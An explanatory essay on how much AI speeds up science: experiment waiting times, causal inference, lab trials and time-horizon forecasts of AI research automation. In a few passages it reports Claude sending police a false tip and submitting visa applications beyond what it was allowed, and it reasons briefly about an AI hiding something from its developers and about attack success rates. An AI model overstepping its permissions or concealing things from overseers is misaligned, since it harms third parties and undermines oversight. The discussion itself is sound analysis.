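Scientists outside computing have also tested whether AI can supply a missing idea. The best-known case involves Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that work together to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In early 2025 José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it why certain stretches of DNA turn up in very different species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. These stretches travel between bacteria inside a shell, which needs a tail to inject the DNA into its next host. The team's experiments had shown that the shells can take tails from many different viruses, and that the type of tail determines which species the DNA can enter.

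After about two days, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first among five. News reports compared those two days with the laboratory's roughly ten years of research. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, because they had spent much of that time on experiments, while the AI did not have to show that its explanation was true.

New Scientist then reported that the co-scientist had access to a 2023 paper by the same team, which had already described how these stretches of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés agreed that the pieces of the answer were in print, but said that the system had put them together. In terms of hint length, the 2023 paper was a large part of the hint. The system still had to work out that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species, which is a smaller step than the headlines suggested, though experts had not found it obvious. Penadés also told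 the BBC that all five hypotheses made sense, and that his team had begun to work on one they had never considered.

A single success chosen for publicity doesn't show how often such hypotheses are good. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University studied this more systematically with research ideas about language models. In 2024, expert reviewers who didn't know the source rated an AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Once reviewers could see the results, their ratings fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's advantage disappeared.

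The models in those studies are long out of date, but the drop shows that judging a research idea on paper is unreliable. The follow-up took more than 4,300 hours of skilled work to assess 43 ideas, so researchers can't easily repeat it for each new model. Epoch's test of October 2026 is more recent evidence of the same weakness. Models in that test were better at suggesting research directions than at designing feasible experiments.

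## Tasks that require acting and waiting: laboratory work and other experiments

Google's AI co-scientist could suggest how DNA passes between species of bacteria, but only experiments like those in José Penadés's laboratory could show that the suggestion was true. Nobody can finish an intervention task like this by thinking alone, however fast they think.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates questions about what we see from questions about what we do. A shop's records show how much customers bought when prices were high, but not what would happen if the shop doubled its prices tomorrow. Past prices may have been high because customers were unusually keen to buy. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2018) writes P(Y|X) for the probability of Y when we observe X, and P(Y|do(X)) for the probability of Y when we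 make X happen.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they drink a herbal tea (X) and whether they sleep well (Y). Half of them exercise regularly (U), but the researchers don't ask about that. People who exercise drink the tea with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.2. People who exercise sleep well with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.1, whether or not they drink the tea, so the tea has no effect on sleep.

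| | Drink the tea | Don't drink the tea |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 400 people, 360 sleep well | 100 people, 90 sleep well |
| Don't exercise | 100 people, 10 sleep well | 400 people, 40 sleep well |
| Total | 500 people, 370 sleep well (74%) | 500 people, 130 sleep well (26%) |

The survey shows only the bottom row, where P(Y|X) is 0.74 and P(Y|not X) is 0.26. People who drink the tea are almost three times as likely to sleep well, but only because most of them also exercise. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide who drinks the tea, about half of each group will exercise. The probability of sleeping well is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, with or without the tea.

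If exercise had no effect and the tea itself raised the chance of sleeping well from 26% to 74%, the survey would produce the same bottom row. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by thinking harder about these totals, and surveying a million more people would only make the percentages more precise. An experiment in which 50 people drink the tea and 50 don't would give the right answer about 99% of the time.

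Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that such ambiguity is normal. For almost every system of causes, observations alone don't determine what would happen if somebody intervened, and neither more observations nor more computing time helps.

Thought can sometimes replace an experiment if the thinker knows more than the observations show. If the survey had asked about exercise, a researcher could compare tea drinkers with non-drinkers within each group, those who exercise and those who don't. Averaging the two results, weighted by group size, gives the correct 0.5. But the researcher would have to assume that nothing else affects both tea drinking and sleep, and Pearl points out that data of this kind can't confirm that assumption. Bareinboim and colleagues note that where scientists know the mechanism, as in Newtonian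 mechanics, they can simulate the intervention.

Somebody may also have done the experiment already. Pearl argued in 2018 that machine-learning systems based only on associations couldn't reason about new actions. That description no longer fits today's language models well, because they are trained on the results of many experiments, and agents can run commands and observe what happens. But a person or a machine still had to carry out each of those experiments.

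### Three hours of work and six months of waiting

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new skin cream stays stable for six months. A technician spends an hour testing it at the start, another hour after three months and a third hour at the end. Measured by human time, this is a three-hour task and counts as easier than a four-hour programming job, even though the company has to wait six months for the answer.

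Three hours is the right figure for estimating how much labour an AI could replace, but not for forecasting when the cream will be on sale. This difference doesn't show up in METR's tasks because none of them involves months of waiting.

Most projects mix thinking and waiting. Suppose a project needs 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting, and the two can't overlap. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 6 + 40 = 46 days instead of 100, a speed-up of about 2.2. Even with instant thinking it would take 40 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.5.

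If waiting takes a fraction *w* of a project's original time and thinking takes the rest, making the thinking *s* times faster makes the whole project 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the time spent waiting | Speed-up with thinking 10 times faster | Speed-up with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
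| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula applies to a single project. A researcher who works on other projects during the waits could finish about six a year, since each needs 60 days of thought. Thinking ten times faster would raise that to about 60, if the laboratory had room. But if each project depends on the result of the one before, the same speedup would raise the yearly total only from three or four to about eight. AI could therefore greatly increase the number of results a field produces while doing much less to speed up a discovery that takes a long chain of experiments.

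The calculation also assumes the AI needs as many experiments as a person would. If better planning halved the waiting as well, the project would take 26 days and the speed-up would be 3.8.

### A trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, AI systems were outscoring experts on written biology tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. These results didn't show whether a beginner using such a system could do the experiments.

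In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks. They had no instructions, and their only training was in safety and a short course on using language models. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

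The main measure was success at three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

The trial produced only nine complete successes, too few for the main comparison to show much about AI's effect. The data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work turned out to be much harder than they expected. After the trial, they combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible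 range from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. AI probably helped somewhat, but much less than the written tests suggested.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped beginners working on a computer outperform people with only the internet and, on some tasks, experts. Handling cells and liquids takes skills that are hard to put into words, and both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants' use of AI also mattered, since two fifths of those with access never uploaded a photograph, even though one might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. The trial therefore measured people working with mid-2025 models, and an expert or a robot might have got more out of the same advice.

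The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and in fewer attempts. Good advice can't make a beginner's cells grow faster, but it can shorten the experiment by preventing failed attempts, each of which means starting again and waiting for new cells to grow.

### A coffee horizon of two minutes

AI has also failed at some physical tasks that involve hardly any waiting. METR mentions in its list of caveats that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee, while the best software horizon at the time was close to five hours.

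The figure comes from an informal experiment in a London flat. A volunteer acted as the robot's body, sending Claude photographs and following its written instructions. Claude mistook a saucepan for an electric kettle and cocoa for instant coffee. It also misjudged which burner the pan was on. The volunteer ended up with a cup of coffee, but someone who read the conversation counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without help.

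That reader guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes in an unfamiliar house, which works out to one serious mistake per 2.3 minutes of human time. If such mistakes happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of getting through *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/2.3). That chance is 50% at 2.3 × ln 2, or 1.6 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 seconds to 8 minutes.

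This is one attempt in one kitchen with a guessed human time, so it hardly counts as a measurement. Other people's attempts with other models had very different results. GPT-5.5 needed six minutes and made at most one small mistake, and Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes, but two newer Claude models still failed badly. These attempts were all in different kitchens, some of them easier than the first.

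Claude mostly had trouble recognising objects and keeping track of where they were, a familiar case of Moravec's paradox. Better vision can fix that, and in some models it apparently has. The experiment shows that a time horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to performance on physical tasks, but it isn't evidence of a lasting limit. Better vision would not have shortened the time the skin cream needed to age.

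### Laboratory cycles run by AI

AI can also plan experiments for robots to carry out, learn from the results and plan the next round. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI did this with cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other chemicals instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds over six months. In each round GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 received the data.

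Over the whole project, the robots tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another laboratory had reported, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Differences between the laboratories could account for some of the gain. The comparison also covers only one protein. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve others, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

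The reactions took up little of the six months. A plate of mixtures usually had to incubate for 20 hours, so six consecutive rounds required about five days of incubation. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. Ginkgo's staff did much of the other work. They prepared and loaded the chemicals, reformulated solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had specified and improved the cell extract. They had also written the programs that controlled the robots. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the last three rounds took only two months, so setup accounted for some of the delay.

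People had also chosen the problem. Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty told R&D World that the two companies considered several problems before choosing this one. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have since gone further. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes how their AI system identified questions about baker's yeast, recommended experiments and evaluated the results.

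An experiment can repeat the mistake in the tea survey. In the last round at Ginkgo, mixtures with an ingredient called spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for mixtures without it. GPT-5 took this as a sign that spermidine helps. But GPT-5 had chosen which mixtures would contain it, and may have added it mostly to recipes that were already good. To find out whether spermidine helps, the laboratory would have to compare mixtures that differ only in spermidine. Smith and colleagues say this and GPT-5's other explanations are plausible but need further experiments.

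For the same reason, nobody can say how much of the sharp improvement in GPT-5's results in the fourth round came from the AI itself. The team had just given it internet access, data-analysis tools and the other laboratory's paper, and had also improved the DNA and the cell extract at about the same time.

*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Google system that made a mistake of this kind and then caught it. The system appeared to have found better molecules in a search, but controls (comparison samples that show what happens without the effect in question) revealed that the molecules did not really recognise their target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Further analysis of the original data would not have been as convincing as the controls.

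### How much can the waiting shrink?

One reply is that AI will also find ways to wait less, most simply through automation. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on laboratories that run around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy. A week has 168 hours, so a laboratory that never closes has about four times as many working hours as one open for 40. The extra hours help most when samples would otherwise sit idle until somebody arrives in the morning, but they don't shorten a reaction that was already going to run all night.

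Running experiments in parallel can greatly reduce the time spent waiting. One of Ginkgo's plates holds 78 mixtures, each in four copies, and they all incubate together for 20 hours. Parallel experiments help less when the best next experiment depends on the last result. Suppose a process has three stages with ten options for each. Choosing the best option at one stage before moving on to the next takes 30 tests and three waits. To finish in a single wait, a laboratory would have to test all 1,000 combinations. With 20 ingredients at five concentrations each, there are about 95 trillion combinations, so even a very large robotic laboratory has to work in rounds.

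Simulation could make many experiments unnecessary. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes an immunology case study whose contributors reasonably predict that negative results will become cheaper because a computer will rule out failing approaches first. If a team would otherwise have tried ten ideas in turn, each with a 40-day wait, and a simulation correctly rules out eight, the waiting falls from 400 days to 80.

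How much of an experiment can be simulated or sped up depends on how well scientists already understand the mechanism. An engineer can simulate a bridge because the relevant physics is known. A simulation of the tea drinkers would only return whatever its programmer had assumed about tea. Living cells are somewhere in between, which is why Google's researchers wanted their system to learn from real samples. The skin cream company could store some jars in a hot room to age them faster, but someone must first have checked that heat causes the same changes as time.

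The waiting in much of biology and chemistry can probably shrink a lot, especially where it now consists of queues, deliveries and failed attempts. It will shrink least where people need to know the long-term effects of something new, such as whether a drug is still safe after five years.

### Waiting in AI research

Waiting seems to matter least in AI research, because nearly all of its experiments run on computers. Suppose a researcher spends three hours writing the code for an idea and ten minutes testing it on a small model. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the cycle takes 28 minutes instead of 190, a speed-up of 6.8. Much of the work of finding bugs, improving software and trying small changes to a training method is like this.

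Large training runs are different because once a run has begun, researchers have to wait for it, however clever they are. Suppose a run requires 10²⁶ operations and the developer has 100,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Researchers can shorten it beforehand by getting more chips or by finding a method that needs fewer operations, and AI may well help them find such a method.

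The need for chips also limits how much developers gain from running experiments in parallel. In a laboratory, adding a mixture to a half-empty plate costs almost nothing and delays nobody. But if a developer's chips are already fully occupied, running ten experiments at once gives each a tenth of the chips, so each takes about ten times as long. An AI that proposed ten times as many experiments would then only lengthen the queue, unless it was also better at choosing which ones to run. METR's findings about research judgment therefore matter for the pace of AI research as well as its quality.

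Researchers avoid much of this waiting by testing ideas on small models and using the results to predict how large ones will behave. This works well for some properties, such as how accurately a model predicts text. It works less well for abilities that small models lack, and a developer who wants to be sure still has to train the large model. Training on long tasks adds another delay, as Richard Ngo expected.

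AI research has sped up in 2026 despite these waits. But because of them, making coding ten times faster would speed up progress by much less than that, unless researchers spent the saved time on methods that use fewer chips.

Some tests of whether a new model is dangerous involve much longer waits than building the model does. The trial with 153 beginners took eight weeks in the laboratory, after a team of four had worked on it for more than a year. According to METR, AI companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster written tests, and developing safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. If AI speeds up the development of models but not the growth of cells, each trial's results will apply to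 models further behind the newest ones.

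## Forecasts built on the time horizon, and which way they err

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster chooses a starting value, a target and a doubling time. If the best AI system has a 50% horizon of 40 hours (a working week) and the target is 167 hours (a working month), the target is log₂(167/40), or 2.06, doublings away. At seven months per doubling, the rate in METR's 2025 paper, the wait is 14.4 months. For models released since 2024, the doubling time on METR's original tasks was 3.6 months, which cuts the wait to 7.4 months.

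Kwa and colleagues argued in 2025 that errors in the growth rate matter far more than errors in the estimate of the current time horizon. That was true while the target, a one-month horizon, was far away. The best horizon was then 59 minutes, which is 7.4 doublings short of a month, so correcting an estimate that was four times too high would have lengthened the forecast wait by about a quarter. Now that only 2.06 doublings remain, correcting the same error nearly doubles the wait.

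The target is the hardest of the three numbers to justify, because nobody has shown that anything in particular happens at 167 hours. Daniel Kokotajlo used to think AI would need an 80% horizon of three years to automate coding fully. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This change brings the date forward by 1.6 doublings, or 6 to 11 months.

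### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo's forecasting group, AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. This is faster than its authors' median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which one of them wrote, suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and others in the group expected the late 2020s or early 2030s.

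In December 2025 the group replaced the calculations behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old calculations did. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point.

The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) the Automated Coder would take. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the one before.

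A simplified calculation shows why this parameter matters so much. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take *d*(1 − *rⁿ*)/(1 − *r*) months. In April 2026 Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at four months. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly an hour in February, and getting from an hour to a working year takes 11 doublings.

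| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Wait for 11 doublings | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 74 months | Spring 2032 |
| The same | 44 months | Autumn 2029 |
| 10% shorter | 27 months | Spring 2028 |
| 20% shorter | 18 months | Summer 2027 |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter alone can move the full model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and relies more on how much AI speeds up researchers.

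The argument that doublings of the time horizon get easier is that long tasks may not need many skills that medium ones don't. An AI that notices and repairs its own mistakes can keep going for as long as a task lasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI has already reached this stage on software tasks that are easy to check. A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog objects that even a superintelligence would be a finite system with a finite horizon. The reply concedes that ordinary exponential growth is more common but maintains that this trend should be an exception.

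The objection matters less than it seems, because a forecast needs the doublings to get easier only until the target is reached. The more important question is when they start to get easier. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in August 2025 that people seem to need additional skills for projects of several months, but few more for projects of several years. He expected AI to gain this generality later than people do, so he gave only a 10–15% chance that easier doublings would halve the average doubling time before AI reached an 80% horizon of one month. Kokotajlo's figure was about 35%. Moss found that steady and accelerating growth fit METR's data about equally well, so the data can't settle the question.

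By August 2026 the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They gave more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, assumed that the excess doubles every five months, and set the target at 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the target in May 2028.

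Extrapolating AI companies' revenue gave a similar date, and so did the time horizon. AI Futures Project found the agreement somewhat encouraging. It is weaker support than three independent methods would provide, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

Their forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows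 development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate, made without the time horizon, of how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In its March 2025 paper, METR extended its seven-month doubling trend and predicted a 50% horizon of one month between late 2028 and early 2031. Extending the same trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes gives about three hours for February 2026. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours that month, or 7 hours 38 minutes after METR's rough correction for errors in the longest human times. The long-run trend was therefore too slow even by the lower estimate.

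In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher in case the faster recent trend continued. By March, her guess was more than 100 hours for software tasks like METR's. Opus 4.6 had by then solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

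Nobody can score either forecast exactly, because METR's old tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours. But her January median required only one more doubling in the ten months after Opus 4.6, so it was almost certainly too low. The guess of more than 100 hours required three doublings in that time, or one every 3.3 months, which is slightly faster than the 3.6-month trend.

Greenblatt made errors in both directions. Early in 2025 he saw a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by the summer, but GPT-5's horizon in August was 2 hours 17 minutes. He then forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years and cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. Over the following six months, the best horizon on METR's revised tasks rose from 3.6 hours, for GPT-5, to 12 hours, doubling about every 104 days. In a comment on the *Q1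 2026 Timelines Update*, he gave early 2031 as his median for full automation, whereas in August 2025 he had given it only a 45% chance by the start of 2033.

For most of this period, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to 75%. In August 2026 AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. The amount by which AI was speeding up AI research was among the measures furthest behind, but three months later the same group estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario.

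Forecasts that extended the long-run trend have mostly been too late on software, as was Richard Ngo's 2023 guess, while those that assumed a sudden jump in 2025 were too early. These forecasts provide few independent tests, because all the forecasters were looking at the same few models, and a single strong release like Opus 4.6 made several of them wrong at once.

### What a gap does to a date

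A forecast can predict the benchmark time horizon perfectly and still be wrong about when AI will be able to do the real work people worry about. Ramez Naam compared benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and found that the time horizon was 33 times longer on the benchmarks. If that ratio stays constant, AI will reach any given horizon on real work about five doublings (log₂ 33 ≈ 5.04) later than on benchmarks. That delay is 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 35 months if it doubles every seven.

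If the horizon on real work also doubles more slowly, the delay keeps growing. Suppose the benchmark horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, while the horizon on real work is 1.2 hours and doubles every 7 months. The benchmark horizon reaches a working month after 7 months and a working year after 20, while the real-work horizon takes 50 months and 75 months. The delay grows from 43 months to 55, and the ratio between the two horizons doubles every 7.4 months.

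The next table converts some other factors from earlier sections into months. The last row assumes that a project of one working year splits cleanly into 80-hour parts, so an AI needs only an 80-hour horizon.

| Correction | Factor | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count hours of people who know the project, not newcomers | 6 to 16 | 9 to 14 months later | 18 to 28 months later |
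| Require 80% success instead of 50% (GPT-5's curve) | 5.5 | 9 months later | 17 months later |
| Split a year's project into 80-hour parts | 25 | 17 months earlier | 33 months earlier |

Simply adding these corrections together could count some effects twice. For example, the 33-fold gap may already include much of the difference between newcomers and people who know the project. The size of each correction also depends on what the AI is supposed to do.

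### What makes forecasts too early

Poor judgment is the main reason that AI might pass a software target without being able to take over research. In METR's November tests, staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed useful. According to Redwood Research, the same systems can still finish enormous software jobs because, when a program can check the result, an agent can make silly mistakes and keep trying until the checks pass. On other work, it often fails to recognise that it has made a mistake.

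Some evidence points the other way. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which AI Futures Project cites, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste, the skill of picking promising experiments. But these tasks also had checkable answers, so the result doesn't show how well the model would choose a research agenda. Judgment matters much more for automating AI research than for a criminal who has already picked a victim and needs help with the technical steps.

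Missing context slows agents most in unfamiliar settings. An AI that had to run a hospital or deceive a government department would lack much of what the staff know but never write down. An agent at an AI company can search the company's code, records and experiment logs, and OpenAI reports that its agents handle its internal systems very well. A forecast about AI research therefore needs a smaller correction for missing context than one about most other work.

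How much reliability matters depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time and the attacker tries it on 100 unrelated targets. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so an 80% horizon would greatly understate the danger. But an AI that has to hide something from its developers for months can fail through a single slip, so even an 80% horizon would overstate its chances of success.

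Waiting time adds a fixed delay to a forecast. If a project still needs half a year of experiments after a capable AI arrives, the forecast date should be half a year later, whether the time horizon doubles every three months or every seven. This delay matters most for threats that involve growing cells or building equipment, less for AI research, and least for attacks that take place entirely on computers.

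### What makes forecasts too late

A time horizon describes one agent doing one task, but a company can run thousands of copies at once. If months-long software projects are mostly bundles of shorter jobs, as Cotra suspects, running many copies helps more as projects get longer. She imagines manager AIs whose job is to assign work to other AIs. AI agents also keep records far more patiently than people do, which makes handovers easier.

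She cites agents that have written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer). Each would have taken a person weeks or months. METR also reports that on MirrorCode, a benchmark it helped develop, AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. These jobs had unusually exact specifications, so they are weak evidence about projects whose goals change. Copies of an AI also compete for the same chips when they run experiments.

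Problems that no person has solved don't appear on the time-horizon chart, as the 372 mathematical results from OpenAI showed. This omission matters only if a danger depends on a discovery rather than on known methods. For example, a system that discovered a training method needing a tenth of the computation could speed up AI progress even if its time horizon on ordinary software tasks had barely changed.

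The public record lags a little behind the newest models because companies use them internally before release. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, and METR added an early version to its chart on 8 May. Those 73 days are about two thirds of a doubling time at the faster rate. The delay matters mainly for what companies do with their own models, such as speeding up research. Outsiders who want to misuse a model usually have to wait for its release.

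But leaving out internal models can also hide a change in the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. With the internal models included, he argues, that reading no longer works. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

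An AI can cause some harms without being able to complete long tasks. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that, during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, Claude sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved killing and submitted incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. A person could fill in such a form in minutes, so these mistakes did not require a longer time horizon, only internet access and a wrong idea of what Claude was allowed to do.

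Finding flaws in software could work the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert takes half an hour to check one piece of code, and an AI finds a serious flaw in one piece out of 1,000. The AI would find about 20 flaws in 20,000 pieces, even though its success rate is tiny and each task is short. The amount of code an attacker can check may therefore matter more than the horizon. The horizon matters again if the attack then requires weeks of moving through a network unnoticed.

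The risk can also change while the model's abilities stay the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's full report, reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, one of four threats it rates separately, after discovering a gap in its automatic filters that had lasted eleven months. A forecast of capabilities could not have predicted this increase in risk.

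### How fast is AI research at Anthropic?

A forecaster can avoid task length by measuring whether AI progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

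METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

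*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of that acceleration to AI's help with research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

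Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing parts include most of the reasons for the 80% figure and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report is stronger evidence than a company's own statement, because outsiders saw the data, but weaker than a study that anyone can reanalyse.

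Like the time horizon, the index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, and progress on tasks that require judgment could be slower. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four public measures by April, but linked it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The acceleration could have come from one good idea by human researchers, so it doesn't show that AI is speeding up research.

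METR's estimate is close to the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is an observed or expected doubling of the pace. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

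Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not claim that its current models had doubled the pace.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra argues that if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, because capabilities grow through both more computing power and better methods. If the growth rates of these two inputs are *c* and *m*, then doubling *c* + *m* without changing *c* requires *m* to rise to *c* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times its old value. That multiple is 3 if the two rates were equal and 2.5 if *c* was half of *m*. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about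 the size and cause of the acceleration.

Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, then doubling the pace with the same experiments takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers would therefore need a speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because easy improvements run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times.

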